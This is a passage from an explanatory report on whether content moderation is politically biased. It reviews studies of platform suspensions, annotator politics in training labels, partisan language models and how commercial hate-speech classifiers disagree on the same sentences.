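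*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result, which Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved in 2016. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can be equally accurate in its verdicts about both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that the conflict arises before anyone sets a threshold. A model's scores are calibrated if 80 percent of the posts it scores at 0.8 break the rule, and likewise at every other score. If the scores are calibrated and one group breaks the rule more often, that group's average score has to be higher.

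Jiang and colleagues collected 84,068 comments under 258 political YouTube videos in January 2018 and checked in June which had disappeared. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared significantly more often, so YouTube failed the test of equal removal rates. But those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos had more dislikes, which may lead to more reports. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared comments that were similar in these and other factors, including how extreme the video was and whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in it.

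That clears YouTube of bias only if every factor on the list is a legitimate reason for removal. Swearing may be one if the rules forbid it. Dislikes are more doubtful, because opponents can dislike a video for its politics, and a moderator that followed their reports would reproduce their bias. The study also classified the political leaning of the videos, not of the commenters, so some of the comments that disappeared from right-leaning pages were presumably attacks from the left.

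### Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election

After the 2020 US election, Twitter suspended far more supporters of Donald Trump than of Joe Biden. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, October 2024), Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues investigated whether this was evidence of bias.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (MIT Sloan, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, drawn at random from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what each user had shared in the month before the election and checked nine months later who still had an account. Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

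The first percentage is 4.4 times the second. Many studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares odds, the number of people suspended for each person not suspended:

- Trump group: 19.6 ÷ 80.4 = 0.244
- Biden group: 4.5 ÷ 95.5 = 0.047
- Odds ratio: 0.244 ÷ 0.047 = 5.2

Researchers like odds ratios because common statistical models produce them directly, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. But readers often take an odds ratio of 5.2 to mean "5.2 times as likely", which overstates the gap, more so as the event becomes more common. If a moderator removed 80 percent of one side's posts and 50 percent of the other's, the odds ratio would be 4, though the first side's posts would be only 1.6 times as likely to be removed.

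To see whether the two groups behaved alike, Mosleh and colleagues took 60 news sites, 20 each from the most-shared mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news outlets. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* describes this panel as a nationally representative, politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. The panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail relatively well, alongside The New York Times, so it does not seem to have simply marked down right-leaning sites.

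The median user in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group, according to the balanced panel's ratings. The gap was still large when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings. The pattern recurred in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people in 16 countries.

The Trump group therefore resembles group A in the worked example. If Twitter was punishing misinformation, a neutral policy would have produced a gap in suspensions, so the gap alone doesn't show whether Twitter was biased. MIT Sloan acknowledges that the analysis does not rule out bias, and Reason notes that nobody outside the company knows exactly why it suspended these users. Twitter had no policy of suspending people in proportion to the links they shared, so the similarity between the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference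 in suspensions is not evidence of neutrality.

Suspension is also an imprecise measure of political bias, because an account can be suspended for anything it has done. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) studied Twitter users using one labelled tweet from each. Among users whose labelled tweet was neutral, scams made up 23.2 percent of the other tweets from those Twitter suspended, compared with 0.2 percent for those it did not. If spammers favoured one candidate's hashtag in 2020, part of the suspension gap between Trump and Biden supporters would be due to spam rather than politics or misinformation.

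### When the rule itself may be slanted

Conservatives can object that left-leaning experts decide what counts as misinformation. R Street's *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* cites a 2023 Harvard survey in which 90 percent of misinformation experts leaned left, and suggests that this may have influenced early moderation. The Republican-only ratings are a good answer to this objection for news sites, but they do not cover individual claims, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

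Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts on X, where users can propose corrections through the Community Notes programme. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60 percent of proposed notes concerned posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that won cross-party agreement, 70 percent did, 2.3 times as many as concerned posts by Democrats. The imbalance therefore grew when agreement was required, whereas it should have shrunk if Democratic volunteers had simply been targeting Republicans. Republicans were not writing most of the posts either, since Democrats still outnumbered them in a random sample.

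The size of the gap depends on how the researchers guess a user's party. It falls to 1.7 when they use only one of their methods. Community Notes attach a correction and leave the post up, so the study measures how the two sides behave and does not cover removals.

Neither study addresses whether a platform's choice of what to prohibit is itself biased. A balanced panel can judge fairly which news sites are unreliable, but the platform decides whether people should lose their accounts for sharing unreliable news. That choice can favour one side even if every later decision is correct. Reason points out that Trump's supporters naturally shared more claims of a stolen election in 2020, and that Democrats surely shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. A rule against false claims about elections will tend to penalise whichever side has just lost.

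Vaccines are a similar case. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collects replies from fourteen scholars. One of them, David Broniatowski, reported that Facebook's misinformation policies had led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. The policies did not mention politics, but vaccine scepticism had become more common on the right. Broniatowski blames flawed enforcement, since Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content. But much of the gap could have arisen even under flawless enforcement, because the policies targeted claims that one side made more often.

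A rule that mostly affects one political side can still be justified, for example if it prevents deaths. Its defenders have to argue for it on those grounds, because equal error rates would show only that the platform applied it evenly.

### What outsiders can count

Audits that compare removals by users' politics are scarce, mainly because researchers can no longer see the removed posts. Jiang and colleagues recommended that platforms preserve these posts for research. Volunteer-run communities are easier to examine. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang, whose team studied more than a hundred local communities on Reddit. Moderators there were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and Huang said the bias was not limited to one side. A model trained on these moderators' decisions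 would probably learn the same bias.

Audits of large platforms in 2026 have concentrated on reach, or how many people see a post. When a group led by American investors took over TikTok's US business early in the year, users accused the app of hiding videos about immigration raids and Jeffrey Epstein. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that eight academics analysed more than 100,000 videos and found that views of all kinds of videos, including those about recipes and the Oscars, had collapsed during a data-centre outage. The academics could not rule out that TikTok had removed or hidden a small number of posts, because this would not show up in the overall trend.

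An audit can also find bias that isn't there if it counts repeated measurements as independent evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026, making over half a million observations. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, one side seemed to be losing reach, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10^140. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so most of those readings added nothing new. When they used one figure per account, the gap disappeared. The difference that remained in the pooled data came from account size and, on Israel and Palestine, from one side posting mostly in Arabic.

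Their result rules out moderate or large suppression of these accounts on the two topics with enough data, Trump and Israel/Palestine, but does not rule out a small effect. An audit of removals could make the same error. Deleting 200 posts by one user is much weaker evidence of bias against that user's party than deleting one post each by 200 users in that party.

### Who decides which label is correct

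Precision, recall and the false positive rate all depend on who decides which posts break the rule. If that person's judgement leans to one side, the test can miss political bias in the moderator.

Suppose that the labels in the worked example came from annotators who sympathised with group B. They labelled 50 of B's 1,000 posts as rule-breaking, while a politically mixed panel would have labelled 100. The annotators and the panel would agree about A's posts. A model trained on the annotators' labels treats the 50 disputed posts like any other permitted posts and removes 5 percent of them, or 2.5. By the annotators' labels, the model's recall is 80 percent for both groups. By the panel's labels, it catches only 42.5 of B's 100 rule-breaking posts, a recall of 42.5 percent. The model still removes 12.5 percent of A's posts and 8.75 percent of B's, whichever labels are used to judge it. That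 gap seemed to reflect a difference in the groups' behaviour, but it is entirely bias if they break the rule equally often, as the panel's labels show.

The main advantage of the swap test and equal removal rates is that they need no such labels. For the other tests, *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) suggests scoring one classifier against several sets of labels, each reflecting a different group's idea of what is offensive. If its errors rise sharply under one group's labels, the classifier is enforcing another group's norms. The paper argues that a neutral classifier cannot exist, because people will always disagree about the limits of acceptable speech.

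Researchers often compare two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican read the same 100 comments and each flag 10, with 5 flagged by both. They agree on 90 comments, but two people who each flagged 10 at random would still agree on about 82, because both would accept most comments.

- Agreement expected by chance: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82
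- Kappa: (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two readers agree much less than the 90 percent suggests. Kappa does not measure the direction of disagreement. It would be 0.44 whether each reader had excused insults against the other party or they had merely differed over swearing. An auditor therefore has to read the ten disputed comments, or at least count how many attack each party. Overall accuracy can also fail to reflect a political shift. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, found that giving a model a political persona hardly changed its accuracy but did change how readily it labeled content harmful.

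A politically mixed panel seems the natural source of correct labels for a site that serves everyone. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) offers preliminary evidence that combining the judgements of different kinds of crowd workers may reduce political bias. But a panel that must agree across party lines will tend to reach no verdict on the posts that divide the parties. In the data that Renault and colleagues studied, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 won enough agreement to appear. The other notes may have been poor, or perhaps no note about Biden could have satisfied both sides.

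For the supporters' group that allows insults against its rivals, the correct labels are the decisions of its own moderators, not those of a balanced panel.

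## How annotators' politics enter the training labels

If the supporters' group had thousands of its moderators' past decisions, it could train a model on them. Without that record, it has to use a model trained on other people's labels, and those people may not share the group's politics. Their views can affect the model when researchers recruit annotators, when annotators interpret their instructions, and when a vote turns several opinions into one label. A language model also picks up political leanings from the text it learns from before anyone trains it to moderate.

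### Recruitment and instructions

Often only a few people label the posts, and they are far from typical. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxic language, had three annotators per language, all staff or students, many of them studying artificial intelligence. For *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), two people with postgraduate degrees labelled the comments. Both projects asked their annotators about their political leanings, so later users can at least see whose judgement the labels reflect. Some older projects deliberately chose crowdworkers with liberal views, according to *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021).

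Researchers can ask annotators for their own opinion or tell them to apply a written rule. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, annotators applied Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The researchers slipped posts with known answers into each batch, and anyone who mislabeled them had to redo the batch. This catches carelessness, but if the hidden posts were clear cases, an attentive annotator who applied the policy more strictly to one political side would probably still pass.

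Annotators' personal preferences are hard to keep out of their labels. *Who and What?* (2026) examined which annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings, and only two held up in all three splits of the data: whether the annotator was fine with seeing that particular post, and whether the annotator thought a site should remove it. The ratings therefore partly reflected what annotators wanted done with the posts.

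### Labels from men and from women

Binns and colleagues trained classifiers on different groups' labels and compared the results. They used an existing collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which ten crowdworkers had rated each comment for toxicity. About 56 percent of the workers were men and 29 percent women; the rest gave another answer or none.

For each comment that both men and women had rated, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from the men, ten from the women, or ten from a balanced mix, and averaged them. They made ten training sets of each kind and trained 30 simple classifiers, which judged a comment by the words and word pairs in it. Then they tested the classifiers on new comments, with men's, women's or mixed labels as the answer key. These were the average recall figures:

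| Labels used for training | Recall by men's labels | Recall by women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 42% |
| Women's | 47% | 43% |

Switching the training labels changed recall by one percentage point, while switching the test labels changed it by four. Classifiers trained on women's labels matched women's judgements no better than the others did. One reason may be that women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which makes their labels harder for any model to match. The paper describes the result as more false positives by women's standards, but its figures show more false negatives and similar false positive rates.

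The experiment matters mainly for its method. Binns and colleagues chose gender because they could easily draw equal samples of men and women, and they warned against general conclusions about either group. They thought companies would care more about political divisions, such as whether a classifier flags liberal comments more often than conservative ones.

### Beliefs about race and free speech

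Sap and colleagues examined annotators' politics directly in two studies. In the first, 641 Americans (59 percent liberal, 29 percent conservative) rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five merely contained swearwords. Participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes: support for a right to offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, belief in one correct form of English, empathy and altruism.

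The table shows how some of these traits correlated with the ratings. A minus sign means that people with more of the trait gave lower ratings.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts, rated for racism | African American English, rated for racism | Swearing, rated for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | no clear link |
| Support for offensive speech | −0.47 | no clear link | no clear link |
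| Belief that hate speech harms | 0.53 | no clear link | no clear link |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | no clear link | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts. Annotators' racist beliefs predict about a third of the variation in their ratings of the anti-Black posts, and conservative politics predicts about a fifth. For the posts in African American English, each predicts less than 1 percent.

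The large correlations partly reflect the choice of posts. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and several posts expressed these same views, for example by asking why there is no white history month. People seldom call an opinion racist if they hold it themselves. The finding still matters for moderation, because many political posts express opinions that some annotators share and others detest.

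In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning by itself no longer had a significant effect. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference was largest for posts containing a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. Across the two studies, conservatives tended to rate anti-Black posts more mildly than liberals did but posts in African American English more harshly, so a site could not convert one group's labels into the other's by moving a threshold.

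Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. They suggest that Perspective's scores for these posts were too low, much like the first group's ratings. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and a correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rank posts in a similar order, not whether either set is too low.

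### Five votes, one label

Most datasets reduce several opinions to one label, often by majority vote. Suppose that annotators come from two camps, and that members of the first flag the parasite comment 80 percent of the time and members of the second 30 percent. Five annotators, drawn independently from the pool, vote on the comment. If 75 percent of the pool belongs to the first camp, the chance p that any one annotator flags it is

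p = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675

The comment counts as a violation if at least three of the five flag it, and the probability of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.80

The same calculation for other pools gives these results:

| First camp's share of the pool | One annotator flags the comment | A majority of five flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 94% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
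| 25% | 42.5% | 36% |
| 0% | 30% | 16% |

Majority voting exaggerates the difference between pools. Individual annotators from the 75 percent pool flag the comment 25 percentage points more often than those from the 25 percent pool, but the gap between the majority labels is 44 points. Hiring more annotators from the same pools widens the gap further, because with more votes the label depends less on chance and more on who is in the pool. With 101 votes per comment, the 75 percent pool would label it a violation almost every time and the 25 percent pool about 6 percent of the time.

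Training can widen the gap again. A model might learn from thousands of comments like this one and score each by the share of similar comments labeled as violations. It would score them at about 0.80 with labels from the first pool and 0.36 with labels from the second. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then remove all such comments in the first case and none in the second, although both pools included both camps.

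### From partisan labels to partisan models

Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, followed party differences from the annotators into the trained models. They collected comments on LGBTQ+ news from the YouTube channels of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. A Republican, a Democrat and an Independent each marked whether a comment was positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant towards LGBTQ+ people, for 3,750 comments in all. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on each party's labels and ran the three copies on 150,000 new comments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

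| Pair | Agreement between people | Agreement between models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Republicans and Independents | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The models' labels agreed with each other more than the annotators' did, probably because training averaged out individual quirks. But the model trained on Republicans' labels still differed from the other two by at least as much as the annotators differed by party.

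General models without this training also matched Republicans least. GPT-4o mini matched the Democratic annotator's label on 60 percent of comments and the Republican's on 55 percent, and two smaller models showed gaps of three to four points. All these models are now old. The labels describe a comment's attitude, not whether a site should delete it. Some annotators may also have marked a comment as positive because they agreed with it. For example, one Republican gave that label to a comment celebrating a boycott with the words "go woke go broke".

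Pofcher and colleagues trained their general-purpose model on majority labels, so they had to drop the 11.3 percent of comments that had received three different labels. These were the comments people disagreed about most, so a moderation model trained this way would have the least guidance where users are most likely to dispute its decisions.

### Politics in the pretraining text

A model can acquire a political leaning even if every annotator is impartial. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They gave separate copies extra training on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out text that seemed hateful. Then they trained every copy on the same hate speech labels.

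Overall accuracy hardly changed. On one of the two hate speech datasets it stayed between 88.3 and 88.8 percent, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The scores for hate speech against particular groups moved further:

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
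| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning models scored higher at identifying hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people. The paper also reports that right-leaning models scored higher for dominant groups such as men and white people. This pattern is less consistent, because the model trained on right-leaning Reddit had the worst score for men. The differences are at most about three points. The scores combine two kinds of error, so readers can't tell from them whether a lower-scoring model missed hateful posts or flagged harmless ones.

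Feng and colleagues suggest combining the partisan models. On the same dataset, this raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, from 88.8 percent for the best single model. Combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so the political mix may not account for all of the gain.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models. About 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side, and among these there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two smaller datasets that developers later used to shape one model's answers, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to 1. Across eight policy issues, the positions that models expressed correlated strongly with those in their training text, at 0.88 on average.

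That correlation does not prove that the text caused the models' positions. The political positions in the pretraining datasets were so similar that a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also did not test moderation, so the RoBERTa experiment remains the more direct evidence that political text can change which posts a model flags. The influence of pretraining text matters especially for policy-as-prompt, where the site collects no labels of its own.

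### How far the public disagrees

The voting example assumed a 50-point gap between the camps, but surveys about hate speech find much smaller ones. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a platform and judge descriptions of posts, ranging from criticism to incitement, that targeted Black, white, Jewish or Palestinian people. Democrats and Republicans both gave higher priority to removing posts that targeted Black or Jewish people than those that targeted white people, and neither group was harsher on posts from the other party. Only Democrats gave Palestinians more protection than white people.

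The parties differed mainly over how much to remove. In most conditions, Democrats were 10 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to take posts down, including posts that attacked white people. Gaps of this size matter less once annotators vote. Suppose one camp flagged a post 65 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. A pool with 75 percent of its annotators from the first camp would label the post a violation 70 percent of the time, and a pool with 25 percent would do so 57 percent of the time, a difference of 13 points instead of 44.

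Participants also guessed what a typical member of the other party would do, and each party thought the other was more selective than it was, though not about every group. Democrats thought Republicans would remove more attacks on white people, and fewer on Black people, than Republicans actually did. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would act against attacks on white and Jewish people, but their guesses about Black and Palestinian targets were fairly accurate.

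The pattern is similar abroad. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals". In total, 72 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, ranging from 56 percent in the United States to 82 percent in France. People on the right were less likely to want either in eight of the countries, with gaps from 14 points in France to 24 in Britain. Ideology made no clear difference in Slovakia and South Africa. How much people valued free speech compared with preventing harm predicted their answers in all ten countries.

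Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether to remove false news. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans a set of headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found each one false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69 percent of the time and Republicans 34 percent. The gap was about as wide among people who accepted that the headline was false, so the dispute was not only about facts. Democrats also favoured their own side. They wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64 percent of those that suited Democrats. Republicans treated both kinds alike.

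If two camps rank posts in the same order and differ only over how many to remove, a site can train one model and give each camp its own threshold. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that this would work for much racial and ethnic hate speech. It would work less well for posts in African American English, which Sap and colleagues found that conservatives judged more strictly. None of these surveys covered insults to a party's voters, where party loyalty might matter more than it does for attacks on ethnic groups.

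### Balancing, keeping or predicting the labels

The simplest remedy is to recruit equal numbers of annotators from each political camp. This stops one side from outvoting the other across a whole dataset, but it does not settle the disputed posts. In the voting example, a balanced pool labels the parasite comment a violation 59 percent of the time, so near-identical comments would often get opposite labels depending on which annotators voted.

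People outside both camps can also change the result. Suppose a panel of one member from each camp and one Independent votes on a comment. The panel labels it a violation 74 percent of the time if the Independent judges like the first camp, and 43 percent if the Independent judges like the second. Pofcher and colleagues used one annotator from each party and one Independent, and the Independents agreed with Democrats more often than with Republicans.

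A panel balanced by party can still be unbalanced in other ways. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that polarised toxicity labels in several datasets were consistently linked to annotators' ethnicity and gender. Adding members of the group under attack does not always make the labels stricter. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses disagreements within a group, for example over whether its members may use a reclaimed slur.

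A dataset can instead keep every label. Sap and colleagues recommend training models to predict the distribution of opinions, for example that 55 percent of annotators would flag the parasite comment. A site could then send comments that divide annotators to a person. But a comment could reach 55 percent because it is politically disputed, with 80 percent of one political camp and 30 percent of the other flagging it, or because it is borderline, with 55 percent of each camp flagging it. A site may want to handle these cases differently, but it can tell them apart only if the dataset also records the annotators' politics. Like a majority label, the percentage also depends on who is in the annotator pool.

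*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) models how individual annotators would rate a post, based on traits such as education, age, race and political ideology. A site could compare the predicted verdicts of liberals and conservatives, or let the predicted votes of a chosen jury of annotators decide. Few annotators rate each text, with an average of about four in one of the paper's two datasets and six in the other. If 30 percent of a pool is conservative, about a quarter of texts with four randomly drawn annotators will have no conservative rating, and the model has to infer how a conservative would have rated them.

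Researchers have looked for ways to fill such gaps. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) examined how well supporters of one party can predict what offends the other. The wrong guesses that Solomon and colleagues recorded suggest that labels based on such predictions would need checking. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) has a language model rate comments as if it were an annotator with a given demographic profile. These ratings could reflect a stereotype of the group instead of its members' real opinions.

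Even accurate profiles of annotators may not predict their ratings well. In *Who and What?*, annotators' opinions of the particular post predicted toxicity ratings consistently, but their demographics and general attitudes did not. A model given an annotator's party, age and race still lacks that opinion, and asking the annotator is the only sure way to get it.

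## How commercial systems differ on the same sentence

A site that buys moderation from a vendor usually cannot choose the annotators or read their labels, but it can compare vendors by sending each the same sentences. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* with seven systems and more than a million sentences about 125 groups of people. The scores differed so much that a site choosing a vendor is also choosing a standard, often without knowing what it is.

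### How the test worked

Fasching and Lelkes built their sentences from parts. Each hostile sentence starts with "all" or "some", names a group and adds an insult, such as "are a plague on society". Almost all then continue with one of 70 endings: 25 weak incitements ("and we can't let them continue unchecked"), 25 strong ones ("and they need to be wiped out") or 20 calls to action ("Let's burn their building down"). With "no ending" as the 71st option, the total is

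2 openings × 125 groups × 54 insults × 71 endings = 958,500 sentences

The paper mentions 55 insults, but its total is consistent with 54. Positive and neutral sentences, which test for false alarms, bring the stated total to 1,336,750. Seventeen of the groups are ideological. The full list includes Democrats, Republicans, "woke people", Christians, veterans and anti-vaxxers, as well as many slurs.

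The seven systems were Perspective, two moderation endpoints (from OpenAI and the French company Mistral) and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The general models received a short prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 10 and a verdict on whether the text needed flagging. The prompt did not define hate speech, because the researchers wanted to see each model's default standard. They had already tried ten prompts with varying definitions on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers hardly changed.

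On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hostile sentences an average of 0.943 and Perspective gave them 0.514. Mistral Large averaged 0.797 and GPT-4o 0.569, with the other three systems in between. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.014 for Mistral's endpoint and 0.747 for OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes describe OpenAI's endpoint as less consistent, but a wide spread can be a virtue because the sentences vary in severity. Some demand extermination, while one complains that some Boomers are too sensitive, and a system that gives nearly all of them the top score is not distinguishing between them.

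Across all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822 on average, those about race 0.786 and those about ideology 0.557. The difference partly reflects the choice of names, since five of the eight names for sexual orientation appear to be slurs, which tend to raise scores.

The averages also reflect threats more than insults, because for each group, 108 of the 7,668 hostile sentences contain only an insult, like the parasite comment, while nearly two-thirds contain strong incitement or a call to action.

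### The same score, different verdicts

These are the average scores for hostile sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

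Suppose a sentence about woke people gets exactly these scores. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it if it used Mistral's endpoint, DeepSeek, Claude or Perspective, but leave it up if it used GPT-4o or OpenAI's endpoint. At a threshold of 0.7, the site would remove it only if it used Mistral's endpoint. The same sentence about Christians would be removed under every system at 0.5, but at 0.7 it would stay up under Claude, Perspective and GPT-4o. Changing vendors could therefore reverse a decision even if the site's policy stayed the same.

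But part of the apparent disagreement comes from applying a threshold of 0.5 to every vendor when their scales don't match. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the endpoints' flagging decisions that OpenAI's endpoint flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. By those cut-offs, both would flag the sentence about woke people, though OpenAI's score is only just high enough.

An endpoint's score measures confidence that a text belongs to a category, while the general models rated how severe the hate speech was. A model that is certain a comment is mildly hateful could therefore give it a high confidence score and a low severity score. The spreads reported for the general models are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that the researchers converted each rating by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. A rating of 5, which the prompt labels "moderate hate speech", would then become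 0.44. GPT-4o's score of 0.464 for woke people would mean slightly more than moderate hate speech, but a threshold of 0.5 would not flag it.

Perspective scores toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If the scores were accurate there, four out of five comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 3 percent of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score would be much lower:

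4 × (3 ÷ 97) = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%

The general models didn't apply a single cut-off to their own ratings either. Mistral Large began to flag sentences about Christians and woke people at a score of about 0.4, sentences about Asians at about 0.5, and sentences containing slurs against Black people only above 0.6. It refused to rate many sentences with slurs, so its results are less reliable. The endpoints used the same cut-off for every group, but this doesn't make them fairer, because the scores may already be biased.

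A site can avoid some of these problems by testing vendors on its own posts. Its moderators could label a few hundred, find the threshold at which each vendor wrongly flags 5 percent of the permitted posts, and compare the share of prohibited posts each vendor catches at that threshold. Fasching and Lelkes had no human judgements for comparison, so their study shows that the vendors disagree but not which is closest to any community's view. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they are now collecting data for that comparison. In the same article, Lelkes complains that technology companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". But a single standard shared by all vendors would suit the debate forum and the supporters' group even less, because they can currently buy from vendors with different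 standards.

### Political opinion as a protected category

Comparing two groups within one system avoids the problem of mismatched scales. OpenAI's endpoint scored sentences about Christians 0.397 higher than sentences about woke people, more than three times the next largest gap. This gap is expected, because OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not politics. A site that ignores the separate harassment score could therefore leave up an insult to woke people that a site that uses it would remove.

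Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics, and give race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation as examples. If political opinion is not such a characteristic, their hostile sentences about Democrats or Republicans aren't hate speech, and a low hate score is correct. They included unprotected groups deliberately, to see whether the systems applied consistent principles. The low average for ideology is therefore weak evidence of political bias, because it may only show that some systems follow the common rule that hate speech must target a protected characteristic.

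Whether the rule is a good one is itself a political question. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries, which forbids discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion". The treaty binds states, not companies, and does not require anyone to delete insults to a party's voters. It also protects free expression, and a site that shielded parties from contempt as strictly as it shields religions would have to remove much ordinary political argument. Still, the treaty lists political opinion alongside race and religion, so a vendor that leaves political opinion out of its own protected categories has made a choice.

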